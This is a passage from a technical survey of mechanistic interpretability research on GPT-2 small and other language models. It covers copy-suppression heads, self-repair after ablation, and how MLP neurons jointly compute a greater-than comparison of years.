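McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5 per cent of predictions on which head 10.7 had the greatest effect, and found all three steps in 80 per cent of the sample. To look for the mechanism in the weights, they then calculated how attending to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would change every token's logit through the OV circuit. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

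To test the QK circuit, McDougall and colleagues built a query from the unembedding vector of one token, to represent a confident prediction of that token, and compared it with keys for every token in the vocabulary. In 95.7 per cent of cases, the strongest match was with the same token. GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the head might have been matching identical tokens, as a duplicate-token head does. To rule this out, they built the queries from input tokens instead, and the match became much weaker.

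Neither percentage shows how much of the head's behaviour on real text is copy suppression. To estimate that, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept only the information from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of these only the component that lowers that token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages. They then measured how far the model's predicted probabilities moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

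effect explained = 1 − (divergence when only copy suppression remains) / (divergence when the head's whole direct effect is gone)

Copy suppression explained 76.9 per cent of the head's direct effect on the output, and this direct effect accounts for most of the head's effect on the loss. The percentage depends on the measure. Copy suppression explained 82 per cent of the head's average effect on the loss, but only 45 per cent when increases and decreases could not cancel. Zero is also the wrong baseline, because keeping just one half of the mechanism explained more than 50 per cent of the effect for many other heads too.

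A stricter test showed that the account of where the head attends is incomplete. McDougall and colleagues calculated the attention scores from the unembedding directions of the earlier tokens alone, which explained only 25 per cent of the effect. Adding related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitting two extra numbers for each token raised this to 61 per cent. So the head's query must also use some information that doesn't correspond directly to a predicted word.

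It is also unclear why training produces such heads. Removing head 10.7's direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits the idea of hedging. But McDougall and colleagues note that the head could have formed to correct crude copying by earlier layers, and that better-calibrated confidence could be a side effect. The head helps on average, but it makes almost as many individual predictions worse as it makes better.

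### How less suppression looks like repair

Copy suppression explains part of what happened when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. A head that suppresses a predicted token has less to suppress once the prediction is gone. The invented numbers below show the effect on the logit difference:

| Source of contribution | Intact model | Name mover removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
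| Negative head | −1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Backup head | 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.5 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

The name mover contributed 3, but removing it lowers the total by only 0.5. The negative head accounts for 1 of the 2.5 units of repair because it stops subtracting from the total, not because it takes over the name mover's role. Even without the backup head, the total would fall by 2 instead of 3.

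McDougall and colleagues did the same calculation for GPT-2 small. If x is a later part's contribution to the logit difference in the intact model and y is its contribution after the name movers are gone, its share of the repair is

(y − x) / Σ (y − x)

with the sum taken over all later parts. The two negative heads together accounted for 39 per cent. The remaining 61 per cent is the net change in everything else, including the backup heads.

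To check that the negative heads respond to the name movers, McDougall and colleagues replaced only the name-mover output that the negative heads receive with output from sentences with random names. Normally the negative heads attend much more to "Mary" than to "John". After the change, this difference fell to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. This explains why the heads stop opposing "Mary", but not why head 10.7 began to support "Mary" in the original experiment, since a suppressor without its target should have an effect of about zero.

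The negative heads also compensate for each other. Head 11.10 comes after head 10.7, so if 10.7 has already suppressed a prediction, 11.10 has less left to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that 11.10 suppresses more when it does not receive 10.7's output.

Negative heads and backup heads thus react to a name mover in opposite ways, but both reactions protect the right answer when the name mover is missing:

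| | When a name mover copies "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | When the name mover is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | Attends to "Mary" more | Lowers her score | Attends less, so lowers her score less |
| Backup head | Attends to "Mary" less | Raises her score | Attends more, so raises her score more |

### What backup heads respond to

The weights offer some evidence for the second row. McDougall and colleagues multiplied the name movers' OV matrices by the QK matrices of later heads and tested the product on 141 names. When a name mover copies a name, its output tends to reduce the backup heads' attention to that name. This is an example of Q-composition.

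But the backup heads do not seem to read the name itself. When McDougall and colleagues removed the component that stands for "Mary" in the output vocabulary from the name movers' output, most backup heads behaved much as before. In a separate test, adding more of that component to the queries turned the negative heads' attention towards "Mary" but did not reliably turn the backup heads' attention away from it. The signal that suppresses the backup heads must lie mostly in other directions of the residual stream, and McDougall and colleagues could not identify what it represents.

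*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) discusses a possible explanation for self-repair as part of the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that many layers each refine a rough guess at the next token. On this view, several heads can copy names, and the first to detect that a name is needed would both copy it and leave a signal that the task is complete. If that head were missing, the signal would be absent, so a later head would copy the name instead.

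Two observations fit this idea. On general text, the backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation, so they are not only backups. The backup heads also began to copy names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read, though this intervention removes everything else the model computes between the two sets of heads. Rushing and Nanda also noticed that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have backups, which suggests that the hypothesis applies only to some tasks.

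*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) complicates the question of what the backup heads read. It studies the name task in Pythia models and compares two ways of removing the outputs of the heads that retrieve the right name. One removes them from the whole model, and the other removes them only from what selected later heads receive. Copy-suppression heads subtracted less in both cases. Backup heads helped more only when the outputs were missing from the whole model, and otherwise changed little or helped slightly less.

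So in these models, the absence of the retrieving heads' signal in the backup heads' own input is not enough to make them respond, and something else in the network has to change first. This seems to conflict with the direct connection in GPT-2 small's weights, but the models and interventions differ. Gupta and colleagues silenced the heads at every position in the sentence, which may also disturb computation before the final word.

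### Repair without dropout

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero at each step. Backup heads would help a network that often loses parts of its computation during training.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of the intact model's most likely token. They removed one attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts.

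For each layer, McGrath and colleagues compared the layer's direct effect on the logit with the total effect of ablating the layer, which includes any response from later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

The missing difference came from two sources. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Several late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the leading token also lowered it less. They call this normal lowering "erasure". Erasure is like copy suppression, except that an MLP layer does it at the current position without attending to an earlier copy of the token.

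Together, the two responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit at the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. The size of the response followed the size of the loss most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the loss explained 92 per cent of the variance in the response. Almost all of the response there came from reduced erasure, so this close match is not evidence that attention layers take over from one another. Takeover by other attention layers played a larger role when the ablated layer was earlier.

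These results show that a model can develop compensation without dropout. McGrath and colleagues say that their results disprove the dropout explanation, which is right if the explanation is meant to be general, but dropout could still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2 small. The same is true of copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues also found, in a weaker form, in Pythia models trained without dropout.

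If dropout is not the cause, it is unclear why training would use parameters to protect against a failure that never happens in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that weight updates occasionally break part of the network during training, which would favor robustness much as dropout would. Another possible explanation is that training does not select for repair, which is instead a by-product of mechanisms with other purposes, such as copy suppression.

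### Normalisation and erasure

Layer normalisation is another source of self-repair. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. If an ablation makes the residual stream shorter, the model divides by a smaller number, so every remaining contribution becomes larger even if no head or MLP layer changes its output.

Rushing and Nanda measured how much this matters. They define the self-repair of a head as

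self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For a head with no attention or MLP layers after it, the change in the logit is

change = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

where S is the normalisation factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S is 2 per cent larger than S′ (these numbers are invented). The change is then 0.02 · 10 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.31. The small rescaling has made up for 0.19 of the 0.5, because it acts on the whole logit while the ablation removes only one head's share.

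Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text, in models from several families. They used up to a million tokens per model and focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Ablating a head nearly always shrank the normalisation factor. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the factor shrank on 91 per cent of these tokens with resampling ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation.

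On average, rescaling made up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

They also traced erasure to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the layer's 11,008 MLP neurons made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of cases. In Pythia-160M, the top repairing neurons typically lowered the right token's score in the intact model and lowered it less once the head was removed. Different neurons did this on different prompts, and none was among the ten most important for more than 16 per cent of the tokens tested.

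The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens the model hardly compensated, and on others it overcompensated, so that removing a helpful head raised the correct token's score. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

### Does a backup head switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later parts of the intact model already oppose the signal in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal removes that opposition, so in their view nothing new starts working after an ablation. Copy suppression fits this description well, but they apply it to the backup heads too.

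An ordinary ablation cannot test the idea because it compares only two states, with the head and without it. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal gradually. In GPT-2 small, they took 300 pairs of sentences that differ only in having the two names exchanged, and set the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 to different points on the line between their values for the two sentences. They call the position on this line the dose, λ. It is 1 for the normal output, −1 for the output from the other sentence, and 0 halfway between. They then measured how much each later head contributed to the logit difference and fitted a straight line:

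contribution = b + γ · λ

For seven of the ten circuit heads tested in layers 10 and 11, the head's contribution plotted against the name movers' signal was a nearly straight line. The slope γ was negative for all seven, so each head contributed more as that signal weakened. If a backup head were idle until the name movers failed, its contribution would instead stay flat at first and then rise. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13.

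The other negative head, 11.10, had a curved response when only the name movers were changed. It receives much of their signal through head 10.7, and when Ahmad and colleagues changed 10.7 as well, the response of 11.10 became a straight line too. This agrees with the earlier finding that 11.10 makes up for 10.7.

Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in four larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers tested 81 later neurons and other directions, and 68 responded reliably to changes in those one or two neurons, 52 by opposing the signal and 16 by reinforcing it. That ratio does not describe the models as a whole, because the researchers chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and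 falsity.

The evidence for a gradual response is good, but it doesn't establish that every kind of self-repair works this way. Six of the eight backup heads come late enough to respond to the two name movers. Four of these followed the line, while 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response. The experiment also varies which name the name movers write more than whether they write one. Halfway along the line, their output is an average of the outputs for two names, so a backup head that responds to a sign that some name has already been copied might not react. The points used to check the lines lay between those used to fit them, so they show that the response is smooth but not that it is linear. In the larger models, a slight curve predicted these points better than a straight line did.

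A head that gradually contributes more as the name movers weaken still counts as a backup head under the definition used here. However, the results are evidence against the idea that backup heads do nothing until another head fails.

Ahmad and colleagues also disagree with Rushing and Nanda about normalisation. They found that it explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response in the cases they checked in the larger models. Much of the difference probably comes from the interventions. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual stream, whereas swapping one neuron's value for its value on a similar sentence need not.

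### How repair varies between models

Gupta and colleagues separated the different forms of repair in six Pythia models. They removed enough of the retrieving heads' output to take away about 0.8 from the logit difference in each model, and then calculated

loss that remained = contribution removed − suppression released − response of other parts − effect of normalisation

The "suppression released" comes from the two heads in each model that look most like copy-suppression heads. The "other parts" are all the remaining heads and the MLP layers. A negative loss means the model favoured the right name more after the ablation.

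| Model | Contribution removed | Suppression released | Response of other parts | Normalisation | Loss that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
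| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

The three smaller models made up for slightly more than the whole loss, while the three larger ones made up for between a third and a half of it. Reduced suppression accounted for most of this compensation in the smallest model and almost none in the next two, where other parts compensated instead. Some of those other parts may also be suppressors, since any suppression outside the two selected heads counts as part of their response.

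When Gupta and colleagues removed the ten most important retrieving heads from each model, repair was about 80 per cent in the smallest model and about 29 per cent in the largest. This comparison is less even because the ten heads contribute between 1.3 and 3.7 to the logit difference, depending on the model.

The larger models still have active backup heads. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the net response of the other attention heads was only 0.07. But when Gupta and colleagues held 34 backup heads at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond, the loss grew by 0.30. Helpful and harmful responses may largely cancel out, though Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

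The trend in Pythia is not enough to conclude that large models repair themselves less. McGrath and colleagues found about 70 per cent compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with about 32 per cent in the similarly sized Pythia model. They used a different model family and task, and whole layers instead of selected heads. The Pythia trend also comes from a single training run at each size and one task with sentences built from templates.

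### Direct and total effects

An ablation can mislead someone searching for a circuit by making an important part look useless. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, removing heads that contributed 0.80 to the logit difference appeared to help slightly. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation while preventing the backup and copy-suppression heads from responding, the logit difference fell by 0.73.

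Rushing and Nanda think self-repair does limited damage to circuit research. A researcher who only wants to know whether a head belongs in a circuit doesn't need its exact effect, and repair is usually incomplete, so the most important heads still show large effects. But repair hides the effects of some heads much more than others, and heads of middling importance can be misclassified. Repair can also be nearly complete on a narrow task, as it was for the name movers. This is one reason Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for completeness by removing groups of heads.

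The choice of ablation also affects the result. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most, and suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed or using path patching. Even mean ablation has different effects on different prompts. Ahmad and colleagues calculated where it would place the name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, on their scale. The average position was close to the halfway point for both heads, but the position fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40 per cent of sentence pairs with head 9.6 and 8 per cent with head 9.9.

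The safest approach is to measure both a part's direct effect and its total effect. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, later parts are probably compensating, and the next step is to find which ones. The direct effect alone is not enough either, because it includes contributions that later layers normally erase and misses everything a part does through other parts. In McGrath and colleagues' model, the early layers contributed almost nothing directly to the output, but ablating them had large total effects.

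## How GPT-2 small compares years

The circuit for Mary and John consists of attention heads, and Wang and colleagues did not explain the role of the MLP layers. In the year-span task that Hanna and colleagues studied in the same model, the MLP layers do most of the computation, using information from the attention heads. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", every token from "33" to "99" is correct and every token from "00" to "32" is wrong, so the model has to split the hundred possible answers at a point that depends on the start year.

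### The task and its two scores

Hanna and colleagues generated 10,000 sentences from one template, using 120 nouns for things with a duration, such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage". They left out years that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes as a single token. For example, "1700" is one token, so the token "17" is never followed by "00" in ordinary text, and training doesn't teach the model to predict it.

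They scored the model in two ways. If YY is the start year and p_y is the probability of the two-digit answer y, then

probability difference = Σ_{y > YY} p_y − Σ_{y ≤ YY} p_y

cutoff sharpness = p_{YY+1} − p_{YY−1}

If the model gives 90 per cent of the probability to later years and 8 per cent to the rest, the probability difference is 82 per cent. A model that always answered "99" would score 100 per cent without comparing anything, so the second measure, cutoff sharpness, is also needed. That model's cutoff sharpness would be zero for nearly every start year, because it would give no probability to the years on either side of the cutoff.

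GPT-2 small averaged 81.7 per cent for probability difference and 6.0 per cent for cutoff sharpness. Cutoff sharpness is low partly because the model spreads its probability over many valid years, leaving little for any single year. The model's most probable answer was valid in every sentence. The probabilities drop again 15 to 20 years after the start year, and Hanna and colleagues think the model may have learned how long wars and dynasties usually last.

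### How the start year reaches the MLP layers

When Hanna and colleagues applied path patching with sentences whose start year ends in 01, the largest direct effects on the logits came from MLP layers 8 to 11 and from head 9.1. An MLP layer at the final "17" cannot look back at "32", so they next searched for the heads that bring the year there. The circuit works in three steps:

1. At the position of "32", MLP layers 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 process the token.
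2. At the final "17", heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1 attend to "32" and copy information about it.
3. MLP layers 8 to 11 use this information to raise the scores of later years.

The logit lens shows that the heads promote the start year more than any other token in the vocabulary. On their own, they would therefore favour "1732 to the year 1732".

Three of these heads are induction heads described earlier. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are part of the name circuit, and 5.1 responds strongly only when at least two tokens in a row match. All three have a match here because "the year 17" occurs twice, and "32" follows the first occurrence. Part of the second step is therefore probably ordinary induction, although this is an inference from the earlier findings. If so, the MLP layers would turn a prediction of the same year into a prediction of a later one.

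The heads matter mainly for the information they copy. Replacing their values with values from the 01 sentences disrupted the circuit completely, while replacing their queries and keys lowered its performance by 15 per cent. *Beyond Components* (2025) split the QK matrix of head 9.1 into directions and found that several of them attend strongly to the start year.

The list of heads depends partly on the method and on the researcher's cutoff for including a head. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an eighth head, 6.1, in its summary of the circuit. An automated search in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) selected 29 heads.

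To test their own version of the circuit, Hanna and colleagues supplied the real sentence only through the seven heads and four late MLP layers, and gave the rest of the model the 01 sentence. The probability difference was still 72.7 per cent. When they swapped the two sentences, it fell to −36.6 per cent. A negative score makes sense because the circuit now promotes years after 01, many of which come before the real start year.

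### What each MLP layer adds

The four MLP layers have different roles, as the logit lens shows. For three of the layers, Hanna and colleagues also measured how much performance fell when they patched only the direct route to the logits, or only the routes through later MLP layers:

| MLP layer | Pattern in its output | Fall, direct route | Fall, through later MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | follows the start year, with no cutoff | 14% | 39% |
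| 9 | promotes years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | promotes years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | promotes roughly the first 50 years after it | not reported | none possible |

MLP 8 mostly prepares information for the layers after it. MLP 10 mostly affects the answer directly, and MLP 9 does both. The comparison first appears in the output of MLP 9. MLP 11 seems to add an upper limit on how long the event can last.

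The percentages are more useful for comparing the two routes within a layer than for dividing credit among layers. They are not shares of a total, partly because patching a layer with the 01 sentences can hurt performance more than silencing it does.

### Why one neuron cannot make the comparison

Hanna and colleagues then looked inside MLP 10, which has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron has one row in the layer's output matrix, and this row is the same for every text. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, put it, a neuron adds "its activation times one fixed vector" to the residual stream. If s is the start year and y a possible end year, neuron i contributes

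a_i(s) · w_i(y)

to the logit of y, ignoring the final normalisation. The activation a_i depends on the start year. The output profile w_i comes from multiplying the neuron's row by the unembedding matrix, and does not depend on the start year.

A neuron's profile could therefore favour years after 40, and the neuron could be more active for some start years than for others. But it could not favour years after 20 in one sentence and years after 60 in another, because changing its activation only scales or flips the same profile.

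Several neurons together can move the cutoff. In this invented example there are three neurons, three start years and four possible end years:

| Neuron | Effect on 10 | on 30 | on 50 | on 70 | Activation for start year 20 | for 40 | for 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each profile by its activation and adding the results gives:

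| Start year | Sum | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A + 2B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | A + B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | A + C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The cutoff is now in the right place for all three start years, although none of the three neurons makes a comparison. Neuron A always raises 50 and 70, even when the start year is 60 and 50 is wrong. Neuron B only ever raises 30, and neuron C raises 30 while lowering 50.

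This is distributed computation, in which many partial contributions add up to the result. Fewer than 97 neurons in a layer can only approximate an equally sharp cutoff at each of the 97 start years. In a table with one row per start year and one column per end year, a single neuron can only produce rows that are multiples of one another, while these cutoffs need 97 independent rows.

The real neurons behave much like this. Hanna and colleagues patched each neuron's direct contribution to the logits and found that most had almost no effect on the task. Of the ten that mattered most, one promotes later years regardless of the start year. Another lowers the logits of all end years when the start year is in about the last ten years of the century, and a third is inactive for start years from about 10 to 50.

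No single neuron showed the right pattern, but the sum of the top ten roughly matched it, with visible errors. Summing the top 100 or 200 gave a clearer cutoff. The results differed only in scale when Hanna and colleagues repeated the ten-neuron analysis with path patching instead of the logit lens, which ignores layer normalisation. They saw the same kind of summation in the other MLP layers but studied only MLP 10 closely.

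### How this differs from backup and from neurons with several meanings

A model with distributed computation can lose one contributor and still give a reasonable answer. This may look like backup, but in backup other parts change their contributions in response to the loss. Without neuron B in the example, the scores for start year 20 become 0, −1, 1 and 1, so the model no longer favours 30. Neurons A and C contribute the same amounts as before because neurons in the same layer, like heads in the same layer, cannot respond to one another's removal.

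When Hanna and colleagues changed only what MLP 11 received from MLP 10, performance fell by 16 per cent. This suggests that MLP 11 builds on MLP 10's output in this task, rather than only standing in for it, as backup heads do.

Distributed computation also differs from polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A neuron can have a single, easily described role and still supply only a small part of an answer. Neuron A in the example has the single role of promoting later years.

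Work published in late 2026 on much larger models suggests that this combination is common. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Facts were distributed, in that making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

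The 1 per cent figure does not mean that each neuron has only one use. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and promotes "John" for both. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons' activations by their role in the computation. Most neurons in the Qwen model they studied had one role or one that far outweighed the others, though some were truly polysemantic.

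Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers can now understand most neurons directly. Even if that is right, understanding a computation may still require understanding many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their average prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

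### Describing MLP 10 with fewer units

A long list of neurons is not a satisfying explanation, so later researchers looked for a shorter one. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced MLP 10 with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP layer while using only a few of its many units at a time. For an input x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

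output = W_dec · z + b_dec

The entries of z are the activations of the transcoder's features, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ · Σ|z_i|

The first term penalises differences from the original layer, and the second keeps most features inactive. Increasing λ reduces the number of active features but usually makes the imitation less accurate.

Dunefsky and colleagues ran the model on 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", one for each two-digit number. They picked the features whose activations varied most and worked backwards to see what activated them. The strongest connections led through head 9.1 to features for two-digit numbers in the first MLP layer. This result agrees with the original circuit, and part of the evidence comes from the weights rather than from particular prompts.

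Each of the three most variable transcoder features in MLP 10 responds to start years in a certain range, promotes the years after that range and suppresses those before it. Like a neuron, a feature adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so no single feature can compare years. The cutoff still comes from a sum, but the sum over features has fewer terms than the sum over neurons, and they are easier to describe.

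To measure how much shorter the description is, Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the most variable features and set the others to zero, then did the same with neurons. With fewer than 24 units, features performed better than neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because it promotes all the years about equally. When they left it out, a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to do the same. Even the complete transcoder performed worse than the original layer.

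The comparison may be biased in the transcoder's favour. Dunefsky and colleagues ranked neurons by how much their activations vary, whereas Hanna and colleagues had ranked them by how much they affect the answer. Zero ablation may also disrupt neurons more than transcoder features, since many GPT-2 neurons have small non-zero activations on any text, while most transcoder features are already at zero.

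More recent work has found less difference between features and neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders for newer models and found that many features are close copies of single neurons. These copies accounted for over half of all feature activations in late layers. They were also much more likely than other features to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

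Earlier work traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one MLP layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons, and ablating the features' contributions cut accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. They did not test the year features of GPT-2 small. If each year feature were simply a copy of one neuron, we would expect a well-chosen set of neurons to do as well as the same number of features, but nobody has compared them this way.

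### The curve of years

The start years also lie in order along a curve in the inputs to the MLP layers. Hanna and colleagues found this by plotting the residual stream at the last position for 97 sentences, one for each start year, along the two directions in which it varied most. The output of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, showed the same order, but the output of head 7.8, which is not in the circuit, did not. The order was already present in the token embeddings, except that 02 to 09 formed a separate group.

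Hanna and colleagues tested in two ways whether the model compares years by their positions on this curve, and could not confirm that it does. Removing the dimensions that contain the curve made little difference to performance. They then used LEACE, which erases all the information about a chosen variable that a linear classifier could detect, to remove the start year from the outputs of the heads. The probability difference fell only from 81.7 to 64.7 per cent.

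The model must still have had information about the start year, since giving the circuit the wrong year ruins its answers. The heads' outputs may also contain the year in a non-linear form that an MLP layer can use but no linear classifier can detect. Some of the information may also arrive by other routes. The experiment shows that the model can largely do without linear information in the heads' outputs, but it doesn't show that the model normally ignores that information.

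A study of number comparison in a larger model got a clearer result. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The numbers again lay on a curve, but changing the activations along a single straight direction was enough to change the answer. The model compares the numbers in four stages:

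1. It represents the size of each number along its own direction.
2. One attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, which puts both in a two-dimensional plane.
3. Neurons in the layer-14 MLP respond to parts of that plane. Some detect a range of numbers, and others compare the two numbers only within a limited range.
4. Neurons in the layer-15 MLP combine these partial results. Some of them respond positively whenever the second number is larger and negatively whenever the first is.

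Hindupur and colleagues identified 12 neurons, six in each of two layers, that perform much of the comparison. Freezing all 12 greatly weakened the effect of changing the numbers.

Hindupur and colleagues' direction test is compatible with the result in GPT-2. Changing a direction shows that the model responds to it, while erasing it tests whether the model can reach the answer without it. The researchers say that they did not test necessity and that the model may have other ways to reach the answer.

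Some neurons in Qwen's layer 15 seem to make the comparison on their own, which no neuron in GPT-2's MLP 10 can do. This is because Qwen only has to represent which of two numbers is larger, so a fixed output vector that means "the second" is enough, whereas GPT-2 has to promote a different set of years for every start year.

### Where the circuit works and where it misfires

Hanna and colleagues tried other prompts to see whether the circuit performs greater-than in general. They gave the real input only to the parts and connections in the year-span circuit and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

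| Prompt | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| An event "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
| The price of a luxury good ranges from 17YY to 17… dollars | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | 67.8% |
| The same list, with MLP 7 and two more heads added to the circuit | 90.3% |

The price prompts show that the circuit does not depend on the numbers being years. But all these prompts have the same form, with "17" and two digits followed by another "17", so they don't test comparison in general.

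Some parts of the year-comparison circuit also contribute to other tasks with numbers. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found head 9.1 and MLP 9 in GPT-2 small's circuit for finding the next item in a sequence. The head attends to the most recent item, and the correct next item becomes the model's prediction only after MLP 9. GPT-2 small may therefore use some of the same components to get from "32" to "33" as it does to get from "32" to all later years.

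The circuit also activates when it should not. For "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the answer should be an earlier year, but GPT-2 small predicts a later one. It makes the same mistake with years BC, where the numbers should go down. Path patching showed that the model uses the same circuit in both cases.

Other prompts did not activate the greater-than circuit, and the model used a different set of heads and MLP layers. For "17YY is smaller than 17", the model repeated YY, although the greater-than circuit could have produced a valid answer. For "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", it often added one to the last number instead of two.

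GPT-2 small seems to predict increasing years by default unless there is strong evidence against this in the context, which may explain some of the misfires. Hanna and colleagues gave the model lists of random years from the same century, with no upward or downward pattern. When the lists were short, it still mostly predicted a year later than the last one, using the same circuit. This preference gradually disappeared as the lists got longer, and with 20 years in the list, the predictions were evenly split between later and earlier years.

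### Memorised years or a general rule?

These results leave two explanations open. GPT-2 small might have a general representation of size and use it to compare numbers. Or it might have a lookup table, in which the heads supply "32" and the MLP layers promote the years that tended to follow "32" in the training text.

The ordered curve and the success with prices favour a general rule. The lack of causal evidence for the curve, the failures with "smaller than" and the drop in probability after 15 to 20 years fit a lookup table better. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between the two, because the model detects many situations that call for a later number and finds the relevant start year, even if it then retrieves a memorised answer.

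The features that Dunefsky and colleagues found suggest what such a middle case might look like. A table with a separate entry for every start year would not need features that cover ranges. A few overlapping ranges can cover every start year with much less memorisation, and they would work for prices as well as dates because the tokens are the same. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) points to similar findings in arithmetic, where small sets of neurons detect whether a number falls in a certain range.

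Working on limited ranges does not rule out a general comparison, because Qwen's neurons also work on limited ranges, and later neurons combine their outputs into a comparison that holds for all the two-digit numbers tested. However, GPT-2 small has not been shown to use the same information for the opposite question. A model that represented the size of 32 and could use it freely should be able to name a smaller number as well as a larger one.

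## How a small model completes Python docstrings

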